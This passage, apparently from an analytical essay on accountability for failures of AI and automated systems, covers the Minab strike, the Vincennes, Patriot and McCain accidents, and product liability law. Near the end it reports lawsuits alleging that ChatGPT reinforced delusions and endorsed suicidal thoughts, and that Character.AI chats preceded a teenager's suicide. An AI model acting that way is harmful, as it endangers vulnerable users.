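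According to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an official said at the start of the inquiry that investigators would interview everyone involved, "from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike". Those interviews could show who approved the target, but they would be less useful for explaining why two databases could not exchange a note, unless investigators also questioned the people who designed and bought the databases.

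In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court requires to convict. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

### Bad information or a bad system?

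In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, the management professor Michael Santoro (2026) uses Minab to distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, the information is bad, and anyone who relied on it would go wrong. In the second, the information is accurate but the system draws a bad inference from it. For example, if fighters unlawfully used a civilian vehicle once, a targeting system might classify every similar vehicle as a legitimate target.

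Santoro sees Minab as a failure of information, because a person consulting the same database would have made the same mistake. He would hold the analysts, database managers and people responsible for verification accountable. He would hold a system's designers, and those who validated and authorised it, accountable when the system itself behaves in ways they did not anticipate. If he is right about Minab, premise 2 looks strong for the companies that supplied the AI.

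Distinguishing bad information from a faulty model is useful because the remedies differ. Retraining could help a model that overgeneralises about vehicles, but the DIA's record needed updating. Bad information does not clearly excuse the designers, however. Even if a system cannot verify a record, it can read the record's date, and designers can decide what should happen when that date is ten years old.

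Anyone building a targeting tool on the US target database also had good reason to expect that some records would be old and some labels wrong. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, and the CIA's director, George Tenet, later told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years", according to TRT World. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the target database.

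The same difficulty arises in Santoro's civilian example, a model from the software company Epic Systems that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. The model missed about two-thirds of cases at Michigan Medicine, which he attributes to incomplete and inconsistently coded patient records. But if hospital records are often like that, a developer that sells the model to hundreds of hospitals should test it on such records and tell buyers how much accuracy it loses.

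The designers' best defense in the Minab case is that the target-development platform warned its users, who went ahead anyway. A system that blocked every old record might be unusable at the start of a war, since many old records are still correct, and officers who see thousands of alerts will learn to dismiss them. These are good reasons not to block every old target automatically, but weaker reasons to let someone dismiss a warning without the final approver seeing it, if that is how the platform worked.

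A simple check on dates could also fail. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a target after the analyst raised concerns. If the software checked only the date of the last review, the record might have seemed up to date. Checking the date of the imagery might not have been enough either, because the pictures were reportedly seven years old and so would have been taken around 2019, after the fence went up.

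A more useful design would have automatically compared old and new images of every target with an old label. The new walls and entrances might then have prompted someone to look more closely. Software that could compare the images existed, but Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally sent a target for comparison only after noticing something odd. A reviewer with outdated information had little reason to notice anything. Rebecca Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts the main responsibility on the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, but also argues that careful system design can reduce most of the risks of using AI in such decisions.

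So a targeting system should check the age of its data, and not doing so would be a fault in the system even though the data was also wrong. Santoro's recommendation allows for this, because he wants every investigation to examine both the data and the system before reaching a conclusion. At Minab, investigators would need to establish what Maven received from the databases. If the labels arrived without dates or warnings, the fault lies more with the people who built and ran the databases. If Maven received the warnings but did not display them, its developer bears some responsibility, whatever the commanders did next.

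## Operator error and the design behind it

The officers behind the Minab strike reportedly bypassed warnings in front of them. Operators also make mistakes because a system presents information badly or its controls make a slip easy. After three US military accidents between 1988 and 2017, officials first focused on the crews, but other investigators and researchers then traced part of the problem to decisions engineers and procurement officers had made years earlier.

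### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew classify and attack them. Within weeks, Pentagon sources told reporters that overwrought sailors had misread good radar data, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

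Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reconstructs the events almost second by second from the ship's data tapes:

1. At 10:17 local time the airliner took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was 47 nautical miles away, exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats.
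2. A sailor's console briefly registered an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The airliner was in fact transmitting only an ordinary civilian code.
3. One of the ship's guns jammed. To bring another to bear, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.
4. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this. The crew radioed repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening on that frequency.
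5. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a sailor began reporting that it was losing altitude. It was climbing, and Aegis had recorded the climb correctly throughout.
6. At 10:24 Rogers fired two missiles. The first hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that someone had checked the airline schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai is in a different time zone.

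Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed". He thought stress had led the sailor to fit the data to the attack he expected, a tendency psychologists call scenario fulfilment. He found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further and called Iran's actions the proximate cause, because Iran had let an airliner fly into a gunfight.

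Yet both men wanted changes to the equipment. The false F-14 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The device that read such codes was set to a fixed distance and followed a selected aircraft only if the operator moved it by hand. He had left it pointing at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty asked the Navy to look into making the device follow selected aircraft automatically. He also recommended putting altitude on the captain's large screens, which could not display it in real time. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending".

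At least one engineer had proposed something similar during development. Matt Jaffe worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the main Aegis contractor, and had served on ships with earlier versions of the system during the Vietnam War. He told Ding, for *Machine Failing*, that he had argued loudly for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitude readings over time, in their heads or on scratch paper, during combat. His managers had some reasonable objections. Screen space was limited, more information might overwhelm the crew, and the width of the radar beam could distort the calculation. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for one.

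A second possible design fault concerns how Aegis numbered aircraft. Dotterway's master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), drew on the inquiry's data and on interviews with Rogers. According to the thesis, the Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had labelled it 4131, and Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting anyone. Another ship then gave the number 4474 to an American attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in that number and reported the attack aircraft's movements instead of the airliner's.

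The tapes support part of this story. Somebody on the Vincennes selected track number 4474 for five seconds at about the right moment, and that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. But the tapes do not show who heard the result, and Rogers had an obvious interest in an explanation that spared him blame. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of track numbers because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not quite answer Dotterway's theory, which depends on the airliner's old number. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that an excited sailor called out the shrinking distance and his listeners took it for altitude.

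Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading straight for the ship and not answering. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner.

The inquiry did not examine the role of the developer, RCA. By Ding's count, the 153-page report contains over 70 references to Rogers, nearly 20 to the operators' experience and none to RCA. Relatives of the dead later sued companies that had built Aegis, without success.

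### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system took part in 12 engagements, three of which involved friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

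The crews were fairly inexperienced, trusted the automation too much and had very little time. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to shoot. Afterwards the Army Research Laboratory set up a "Patriot Vigilance Project" to study how alert and disciplined the operators were. Its researchers ended up reviewing 20 years of the system's history, and they warned against putting too much of the blame on operators. They thought some of the original ideas behind the system were faulty and had become expensive to correct.

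The most damaging evidence is that people already knew about several of the faults. Training exercises had shown that Patriot had trouble distinguishing friends from enemies. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said it was "puzzled" that nobody had produced a robust fix. Testers had also noticed that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for a missile homing in on its radar, but nobody corrected this or included it in the operators' training.

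The task force wanted operators to have more control over firing. *Machine Failing* questions how much that would have helped, since a crew with one minute to decide and a wrong identification on the screen has little basis for objecting. Raytheon, the main contractor, had improved the software to meet technical requirements and left people to handle the cases it got wrong. Neither Raytheon nor the Army tested whether people could do that job until the design was nearly finished. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army laboratory, recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

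### The John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. About an hour earlier, its captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had switched the ship's touch-screen steering system to a backup mode that removed a safeguard against accidentally moving control between stations. Sanchez had got used to this mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials.

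A sailor meant to transfer only throttle control to the console beside the wheel, but he transferred steering too. The wheel stopped responding, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The Diplomat (2017) explains that the controls were working at the console, an arm's length away. Over the next two minutes the crew shifted steering five times between the wheel, the console and an emergency station near the stern.

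Meanwhile, the ship was turning left, towards the tanker. The console could control the two propellers separately, and nobody had linked them. So when the order came to slow down, the sailor at the console slowed only the left propeller, which tightened the turn. A brief rudder movement from the emergency station made it worse. The tanker's bow struck a compartment where sailors were sleeping and squeezed it from 15 feet wide to 5, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision*. The compartment flooded in less than a minute, and ten sailors died.

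The US Navy attributed the collision mainly to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", and dismissed the ship's top officers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates civilian transport accidents, also investigated. Its report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, instead gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures.

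The NTSB also made 27 detailed findings, which PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reprints. Finding 23 is that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* gives the investigators' reasoning, which is partly physical. A sailor holding two levers can see and feel that only one has moved, but a touch screen gives no such feedback. Yet the NTSB left the touch screens out of its statement of probable cause. The contributing factors it listed there were the bridge team's loss of situation awareness, its failure to follow the emergency procedures for lost steering, and the use of the backup mode. The statement therefore covers the crew's mistakes and the Navy's, but very little about the console.

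The design also had critics inside the Navy. Operators told naval investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault messages because the display was hard to interpret. The people modernising the system had not consulted the Navy's human factors specialists. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would work with the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, to put physical throttles back.

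### Three explanations

Scholars have three main ways of explaining such accidents. They lead to quite different conclusions about developers.

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out *normal accidents theory* in 1984. It applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot follow and trouble in one part spreads quickly. Complex systems need local experts who can use their own judgement, but tightly coupled systems need central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will sometimes fail whatever anyone does. If he is right, investigators should expect to find strange coincidences. In 1979, for instance, somebody loaded training data into a US missile-warning computer at the moment a circuit briefly failed, and the combination produced a false alert of a Soviet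 attack.

Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* are more hopeful. They study groups with very good safety records, such as the crews of American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and attribute those records to experience, deference to expertise and a habit of learning from mistakes. After an accident, they would expect to find tired or badly trained operators.

Ding's own theory in *Machine Failing* starts earlier, when officials buy a system and contractors write its software. Military software projects have typically followed a "waterfall" model, in which the customer fixes the requirements and developers then design, build and test the system. Users try it only near the end. By then a confusing screen is expensive to change, nobody has had much chance to learn how crews will behave, and even known faults may stay in place. Ding cites an estimate from military aviation that 70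 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage. If he is right, investigators should keep finding problems that somebody had predicted.

Developers bear very different amounts of responsibility under these theories. If an accident was unavoidable, no single design choice explains it, although someone chose to build such a complicated system. If the organisation was unreliable, responsibility falls mostly on the armed forces. Under Ding's theory, the contractor and the officials who hired it also share responsibility.

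The three accidents contain some evidence for each:

| Accident | Unexpected interactions | Crew and organisation | Development and procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A track number that may have passed from one aircraft to another | An inexperienced air-defence coordinator; a senior adviser who passed on reports without checking them | No indicator of climb or descent; a code reader that did not follow its target |
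| Patriot | False missile tracks when nearby radars followed the same aircraft | Inexperienced crews who relied heavily on automation | Identification faults known from exercises and tests |
| McCain | Separately controlled propellers in a congested strait | Exhausted sailors without proper training on the console | Touch screens and crowded displays that ignored users' needs |

Everything in the table probably contributed, so Ding looks for evidence that only his theory predicts, namely known faults that did not arise from complexity and that better training would not have fixed. Patriot's difficulty in recognising friendly aircraft comes closest. The problem was already known, and even a more experienced crew would have had only a minute to overrule a wrong answer. The false missile tracks that may have led to the loss of the F/A-18 fit Perrow's theory better, because they arose only when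 radars stood near one another, but they played no part in the Tornado or F-16 incidents.

The McCain case also poses a problem for the high-reliability school, whose researchers see it as a strength when experienced operators can work around official procedures. Sanchez worked around a system he found confusing, and by doing so he switched off the safeguard that might have prevented the collision.

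### The Kabul airlift

For contrast, Ding examines software that worked under pressure. In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The Air Force scheduled arrivals and departures with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, whose developers release small changes often and ask users for feedback. Lockheed Martin had won an earlier modernisation project in 2006, but a decade after officials set its requirements, the project had still involved users very little.

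The airlift needed far more flights than Kessel Run's designers had planned for, and the tool began to fail. Within 12 hours the team had made several repairs, testing them in a separate copy of the system while liaison officers relayed users' needs. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, said this would have been impossible if users had first received the software as one large, finished release.

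The Kessel Run case supports a narrower conclusion than the three accidents might suggest. The tool did break down, so the case is evidence that its developers could repair it quickly, not that it had fewer faults. Kessel Run also belonged to the Air Force, so its engineers may have worked fast as much because they were in-house as because of their method. Planners also had more time to catch mistakes. A faulty schedule could seriously disrupt a mission by leaving a plane without a refuelling aircraft, but planners have longer than a minute to notice. Ding accepts that this was one mission, and that such a flexible method may not suit systems like nuclear command and control.

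### Objections to Ding's account

Ding studies only four cases, all of them American, and started from three known disasters. If most military software was built using the waterfall method, so were many systems that never killed anyone by mistake, and the method alone cannot explain why these three did. Finding out whether it makes such accidents more likely would require comparing accident rates across many systems, which Ding does not do.

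He says he chose these accidents because other scholars had used them to illustrate normal accidents or poor training, which made them a hard test for a rival theory. They also involve different contractors, services and kinds of equipment, so he is less likely to have generalised from one bad company. But they still don't show how much the waterfall method raises the risk.

Hindsight is another worry, because almost any rejected suggestion can look like a missed warning after a disaster, and Jaffe was recalling arguments about the altitude indicator nearly 50 years later. Ding's best answer is an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office. It was published three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown, but the auditors did their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the disaster could have influenced what people told them. They found many limitations in the Aegis tests.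 For example, threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the test range alerted the crew that an attack was coming. The audit is good evidence that the testing was weak and that people knew it, but it does not confirm Jaffe's story, since poor tests and a missing indicator are separate problems.

Training failures also contributed, and on the McCain they may have been decisive. The NTSB found that the crew could have regained control by pressing one emergency button, and would then probably have avoided the tanker, but nobody pressed it. On the Vincennes, the senior air-defence adviser had the airliner's correct altitude on the console in front of him but relied on the shouted reports. Sailors on the USS Sides, a much simpler ship, read the altitude correctly, and their captain decided that the airliner was no threat, but he was not under fire and the airliner was not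 flying towards him.

Ding replies that even a well-trained crew could have struggled with Aegis in combat, and that by the time crews could train on it, it was too late to fix any problems they found. That seems plausible for the Vincennes but less convincing for the McCain, because sailors can learn to press a button without a new console. Still, the bridge's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control, and poor technical documentation made the system harder to learn. Some of what looks like bad training may therefore be the fault of the people who built and documented the equipment.

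Developers' most useful objection is that they built what the customer ordered. The Navy had never requested Jaffe's indicator, and a Pentagon software standard restricted how far designers and users could revise the specifications together. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the requirements in one meeting of a few hours. In earlier rounds of Patriot development, the Army began production even though tests had revealed major problems. Ding's argument is largely compatible with this objection, because he holds senior procurement officials responsible alongside contractors. He adds that established contractors have resisted changes to the waterfall model, which protects their existing contracts. A company that helped keep users out of the process would have a weaker claim to have merely followed instructions.

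### The moral crumple zone

Even when investigators know about a design problem, the operator often takes most of the blame. Bo calls such a person a moral crumple zone, a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the moral and legal damage, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where the public story centred on operators who had only limited control over the automation.

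People often blame the operator because she touched the controls last and her mistake happened at a specific time and place, whereas many people may have contributed to a decision about screen layout. They also assume that whoever is formally in charge must have had real control.

The McCain fits the description well. Sanchez and other officers lost their posts, but the Navy took no comparable action against the people responsible for the software. According to Longreads' summary of a ProPublica investigation, nobody on board really understood the new steering system, which the Navy had installed so that ships would need fewer sailors.

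The Vincennes fits Elish's idea less neatly, because nobody on board was punished, even though the public story blamed the crew and the official finding protected Aegis. Crist wrote a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn. Nor should Elish's idea be used as a blanket excuse, since the adviser could have glanced down at the right number. Before calling an operator a crumple zone, an investigator has to ask what she could see, how long she had and whether anyone had taught her what to do.

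### What follows for premise 3

According to premise 3, if the developer was not the main cause of a failure, no faulty choice by the developer caused the harm. The McCain collision comes close to disproving this by itself. The NTSB found that the main cause was the Navy's inadequate oversight and that the bridge team's failures contributed, but it also found that the design had made the operators' errors more likely. Operators' errors often depend partly on the design. On the NESS test, the sailor's slip and the console's design can both be necessary parts of one set of conditions sufficient for the collision, and then both are causes of it.

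A design can make an error more likely without causing it, however. A critic of the console has to argue that this sailor would not have made this mistake with better controls. That is fairly easy to believe of the throttles, because physical levers would have shown him that only one had moved. A better altitude display on the Vincennes is less likely to have made a difference, given Crowe's view that Rogers would probably have fired anyway.

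For a developer to be accountable, the design choice must also have been faulty. Jaffe's managers had sensible reasons for leaving out his indicator, and a reasonable designer could have agreed with them. The McCain's touch-screen throttles are harder to defend, because they conflicted with existing Defense Department standards and the principles of the Navy's own human-factors team. The decision to use them therefore looks faulty even without hindsight, though this doesn't settle how much of the fault was Northrop Grumman's and how much was the Navy's.

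So premise 3 fails as a general rule, but a developer can still show that its design made no difference or was reasonable at the time. Civilian courts can reach similar conclusions about partly automated products, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it held Tesla partly responsible for a crash involving a distracted driver. In the operator case, the drone's developer could point out that the operator launched in wind above the printed limit. But if the control screen showed only the wind speed at ground level, and earlier users had complained about this, the developer would have had good reason to expect her mistake.

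## Design defects when the accident starts elsewhere

A manufacturer can be liable for a product's design even when someone else starts the accident. American courts have applied this principle to cars since the 1960s, and plaintiffs now make similar arguments in lawsuits about chatbots. Claims about design have made up the great majority of American product liability suits since the early 1980s.

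### Kinds of defect and how courts test for them

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect, which the American Law Institute set out in section 2 of its 1998 restatement of product liability law. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan, as when one drone in a thousand leaves the factory with a cracked rotor. The maker is liable for this kind of defect even if it took every possible care. A design defect is one that every unit shares, such as a camera that low sun can blind. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction or warning, as when the manual never mentions glare.

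Errors in a trained model are usually design defects. Every copy of the drone's vision software contains the same learned settings, so a copy that misses a cable in low sun is working as the developer built it. If the file were corrupted while being sent to one drone, that would be a manufacturing defect. Courts normally compare a product with its specifications, not with what its maker hoped for, so a collision would not normally count as a manufacturing defect just because the developer intended the drone never to hit cables. Counting it as one would make developers liable for practically every failure.

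There are two main tests for a design defect. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. This test suits simple cases, since anyone would expect a parked drone's rotors to stay still. It works less well for the glare case, because few people know how a camera should cope with sunlight reflected off an office block. The injured pedestrian is also not a consumer of the drone, but California's courts have allowed bystanders to sue since 1969 and Florida's since 1976.

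Under the *risk-utility* test, the court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. In the Institute's version, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. An alternative does not qualify if it would have prevented the accident but created equal or greater dangers elsewhere.

States differ over which test to use. California uses both, but allows the consumer expectations test only in cases that ordinary experience can settle. Under its risk-utility test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer expectations test in 2015 and declined to require claimants to propose an alternative design. A pedestrian who cannot afford to hire engineers to design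 a better drone may have an easier case in either state than in one that follows the Institute.

### Larsen and the second collision

Neither test requires the design to have started the accident. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, established this for cars in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), applying Michigan law.

In February 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision struck its left front corner. The car's solid steering shaft began less than three inches in front of the front tyres and ended directly in front of the driver. The impact drove it back into Larsen's head. He claimed that he would have had less serious injuries, or none, in a car with better protection against this movement. He did not claim that the shaft had caused the collision.

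General Motors replied that it had no duty to make a car safer to crash in. It could point to *Evans v. General Motors*, in which another federal appeals court had held two years earlier that the intended purpose of a car does not include collisions, even if the maker can foresee them. Other judges used similar reasoning to reject claims about a Corvair that burst into flames on impact, a Chrysler that broke in two, and a parked Dodge whose sharp fins injured a child on a bicycle. The trial judge in Larsen's case agreed with General Motors and ruled for it without a trial.

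There was a serious argument for *Evans*. A car can always be made safer at some cost, so if judges require protection in crashes, it is hard to know how much they should require. Congress can hear from engineers and set one national standard that manufacturers know in advance. It did pass a vehicle safety law in 1966.

The appeals court nevertheless reversed the ruling. It accepted that a manufacturer must design for the intended use, but thought General Motors had described that use unrealistically, because driving on roads regularly leads to collisions. The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time involved in an accident that injures or kills someone. Occupants' injuries usually come from a "second collision", between their bodies and the inside of the car, which the manufacturer designs. The judges saw no rational basis for limiting liability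 to defects that cause the first collision.

Courts addressed concerns about unlimited liability by requiring carmakers to take only reasonable care, given the state of the art. A carmaker did not have to produce an accident-proof car "or even one that floats on water". Congress had also provided in its 1966 auto safety law that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law.

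The maker's liability is also limited to the injury that the defective design added to what the collision would have caused anyway. If a driver's injuries cost $200,000 but would have cost $30,000 in the same crash with a safer steering shaft, the maker owes $170,000. General Motors objected that such sums are hard to work out, and they often are, since nobody can repeat the crash with a different car. The Eighth Circuit replied that courts already divide damages when several people are at fault, and that the difficulty was no reason to deny an injured man compensation.

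The judges assumed that the Corvair was defective, as courts do when deciding whether a case should go to trial, but did not find that it was. They relied on ordinary negligence, not strict liability. But the principle spread, and the *Evans* court abandoned its own rule in 1977. The Eighth Circuit later described *Larsen*, in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company*, as the landmark case for the enhanced injury, or crashworthiness, doctrine.

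The doctrine applies readily to the attack case, in which false positioning signals send the drone into a wall. Suppose the drone then falls onto the pedestrian and fractures her skull, when an affordable parachute would have limited her injury to a bruise. The attacker started the accident, but the missing parachute made her injury worse. The developer might truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen this method of attack, which would help it against a claim that it should have blocked the signals. It would help much less against a claim about the parachute, because a parachute is useful whatever makes a drone fall. For that claim, the developer only needed to foresee that some of its drones would come down over people.

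A design that makes an accident more likely is different. If a second sensor would have prevented the collision with the cable, the pedestrian would not have been hurt at all, so the missing sensor is a cause of all the pedestrian's injuries.

### Foreseeable misuse and warnings

Courts accept a manufacturer's argument that it should not be liable for misuse when the misuse was unforeseeable, but designers have to plan for foreseeable misuse. In a 1962 case cited in *Larsen*, a baby had died after drinking furniture polish. Although the polish was not made for drinking, this misuse was foreseeable because polish is used in homes where babies live.

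Two other cases in the *Larsen* opinion are closer to the drone. In one, a bus company badly overloaded a bus and sent it along a road covered with storm debris. The debris opened an unprotected valve under the bus, the brake system drained, and the bus crashed. The court still allowed a claim against the maker over the valve's placement, although the operator's error and bad conditions had both contributed. In the other, a truck's driver could not give hand signals with the door closed. The accident also required someone else's carelessness, but that did not excuse the truck's designer.

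Not every court demanded this much of manufacturers. A Texas case from the same period involved a General Motors car whose ignition key could be removed while the engine was running. The court would not presume that the company should have expected people to leave a running car unattended, which was illegal. Today, if a use is illegal or against the instructions, that is some evidence that few people will do it, but a developer that knows people do it anyway can hardly call it unforeseeable. For example, the delivery company's operators may launch in high wind every week, and the drone's flight logs may record it.

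In the operator case, the developer's obvious defense is that it printed a wind limit. Under an influential comment in the American Law Institute's 1965 restatement, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. Under the stricter 1998 restatement, a warning is not enough if it leaves in place a significant part of a danger that the maker could reasonably remove by design.

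The stricter rule makes more sense for drones. A warning works only if it reaches someone who can act on it, remembers it and has no strong reason to ignore it. The pedestrian never saw the manual. The operator may have read it months earlier, and her employer may be pressing her to deliver on time. A lock that prevents take-off above the limit works even if she has forgotten what the limit is.

Warnings are better than locks for some dangers. A lock that grounds a drone in high wind could hold up urgent medicine because a faulty gauge overstated the wind, whereas an operator who received a warning could check the conditions outside. Some dangers also have no affordable fix. A maker need not warn of obvious dangers, as the *Larsen* judges said of knives and axes, but must disclose hidden ones. The judges remarked that General Motors would not have sold many Corvairs if it had told buyers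 about the extra hazard in a head-on collision.

### Calculating whether a second sensor is worthwhile

To decide how much care is reasonable, the *Larsen* judges quoted a formula from a law review article that weighs the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of the precautions that would avoid it. Judge Learned Hand had put much the same idea into algebra in 1947.

For the glare case, let *X* be the cost of adding a second sensor to one drone. Let *p* be the chance that the drone will injure someone in a glare accident during its working life, and *q* the lower chance with the sensor. Let *H* be the average harm in such an accident, in dollars. The sensor prevents more harm than it costs when

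*X* < (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the sensor costs $150 per drone and reduces the number of drones that injure someone because of glare from 10 in every 10,000 to 2. If the average injury costs $400,000, the expected harm avoided is (0.0010 − 0.0002) × $400,000, or $320 per drone. For a fleet of 10,000, the company would spend $1.5 million to avoid $3.2 million of harm, so leaving the sensor out looks unreasonable.

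Fairly small changes can reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Harm avoided per drone | Cost per drone | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $320 | $150 | Yes |
| The sensor costs $400 | $320 | $400 | No |
| Average harm is $150,000, because the drones are lighter | $120 | $150 | No |
| Glare accidents are rarer (*p* = 0.0003, *q* = 0.00006) | $96 | $150 | No |
| Glare accidents are rarer, but the sensor also avoids $60 of harm in fog | $156 | $150 | Yes, just |
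| Original numbers, but false alarms cause forced landings with $200 of expected harm | $120 | $150 | No |

With the original accident rates and harm, the sensor is worth adding at any price below $320. At a price of $150, it is worth adding if the average injury costs more than $187,500.

The last row matters because safety features can create dangers of their own. General Motors' head of engineering told Congress in 1956 that a new part puts drivers and others at risk until engineers have tested it. The row about fog shows the opposite problem. A developer that counts only one kind of accident may reject a precaution that would be worthwhile if it counted several.

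The formula applies in the same way whoever or whatever is to blame for the accident. Glare, careless operators and attackers all affect the decision through *p*, the chance of harm. Attackers adapt to defences, which makes *p* harder to estimate. If operators' mistakes are common and a wind lock costs a few dollars, the developer has a strong reason to fit one, even if the operator is at fault.

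The calculation has weaknesses. It requires someone to put a price on an injury or a death. It also adds up costs and benefits as if they all fell on one person, when the drone's buyers pay for the sensor and pedestrians suffer the injuries. And a developer that has never flown its drones in low sun does not know *p*. The developer can't rely on that ignorance, because the Eighth Circuit held that makers have a duty to test for designs that create an unreasonable risk of foreseeable injury.

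### Whether an AI model is a product

A drone is clearly a product, even when the fault is in its software. It is harder to say whether the law is dealing with a product if the pedestrian sues the separate company that supplied the vision model, or if the AI system is a chatbot with no physical part. The American Law Institute defines a product as "tangible personal property", but includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way.

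The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after months of talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mainly ones that played *Game of Thrones* characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google. The defendants argued, among other things, that the app was a service, not a product.

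Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and earlier judges had rejected product liability claims about violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But another Florida court had found that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product in a case where the plaintiff claimed it had distracted a driver. The judge in *Garcia* similarly treated Character.AI as a product for claims based on defects in the app, but not for claims based on ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages, no way to report problems, no way to exclude indecent content, and characters designed with human mannerisms.

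The defendants also said they had no duty to prevent a user's suicide. The judge found no legal authority for treating them like a hospital with a patient in its custody, but held that by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She also allowed a claim for failure to warn, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. At trial, such a claim fails if the person suing already knew of the danger or never read the existing warnings.

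*Garcia* carries less legal weight than its fame suggests, because the judge had to assume that everything in the complaint was true and other courts do not have to follow her ruling. In July 2025 she declined to certify the ruling for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Those in one of the suits, *Raine*, rely on the consumer expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports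 that in April a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. That order concerned timing and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

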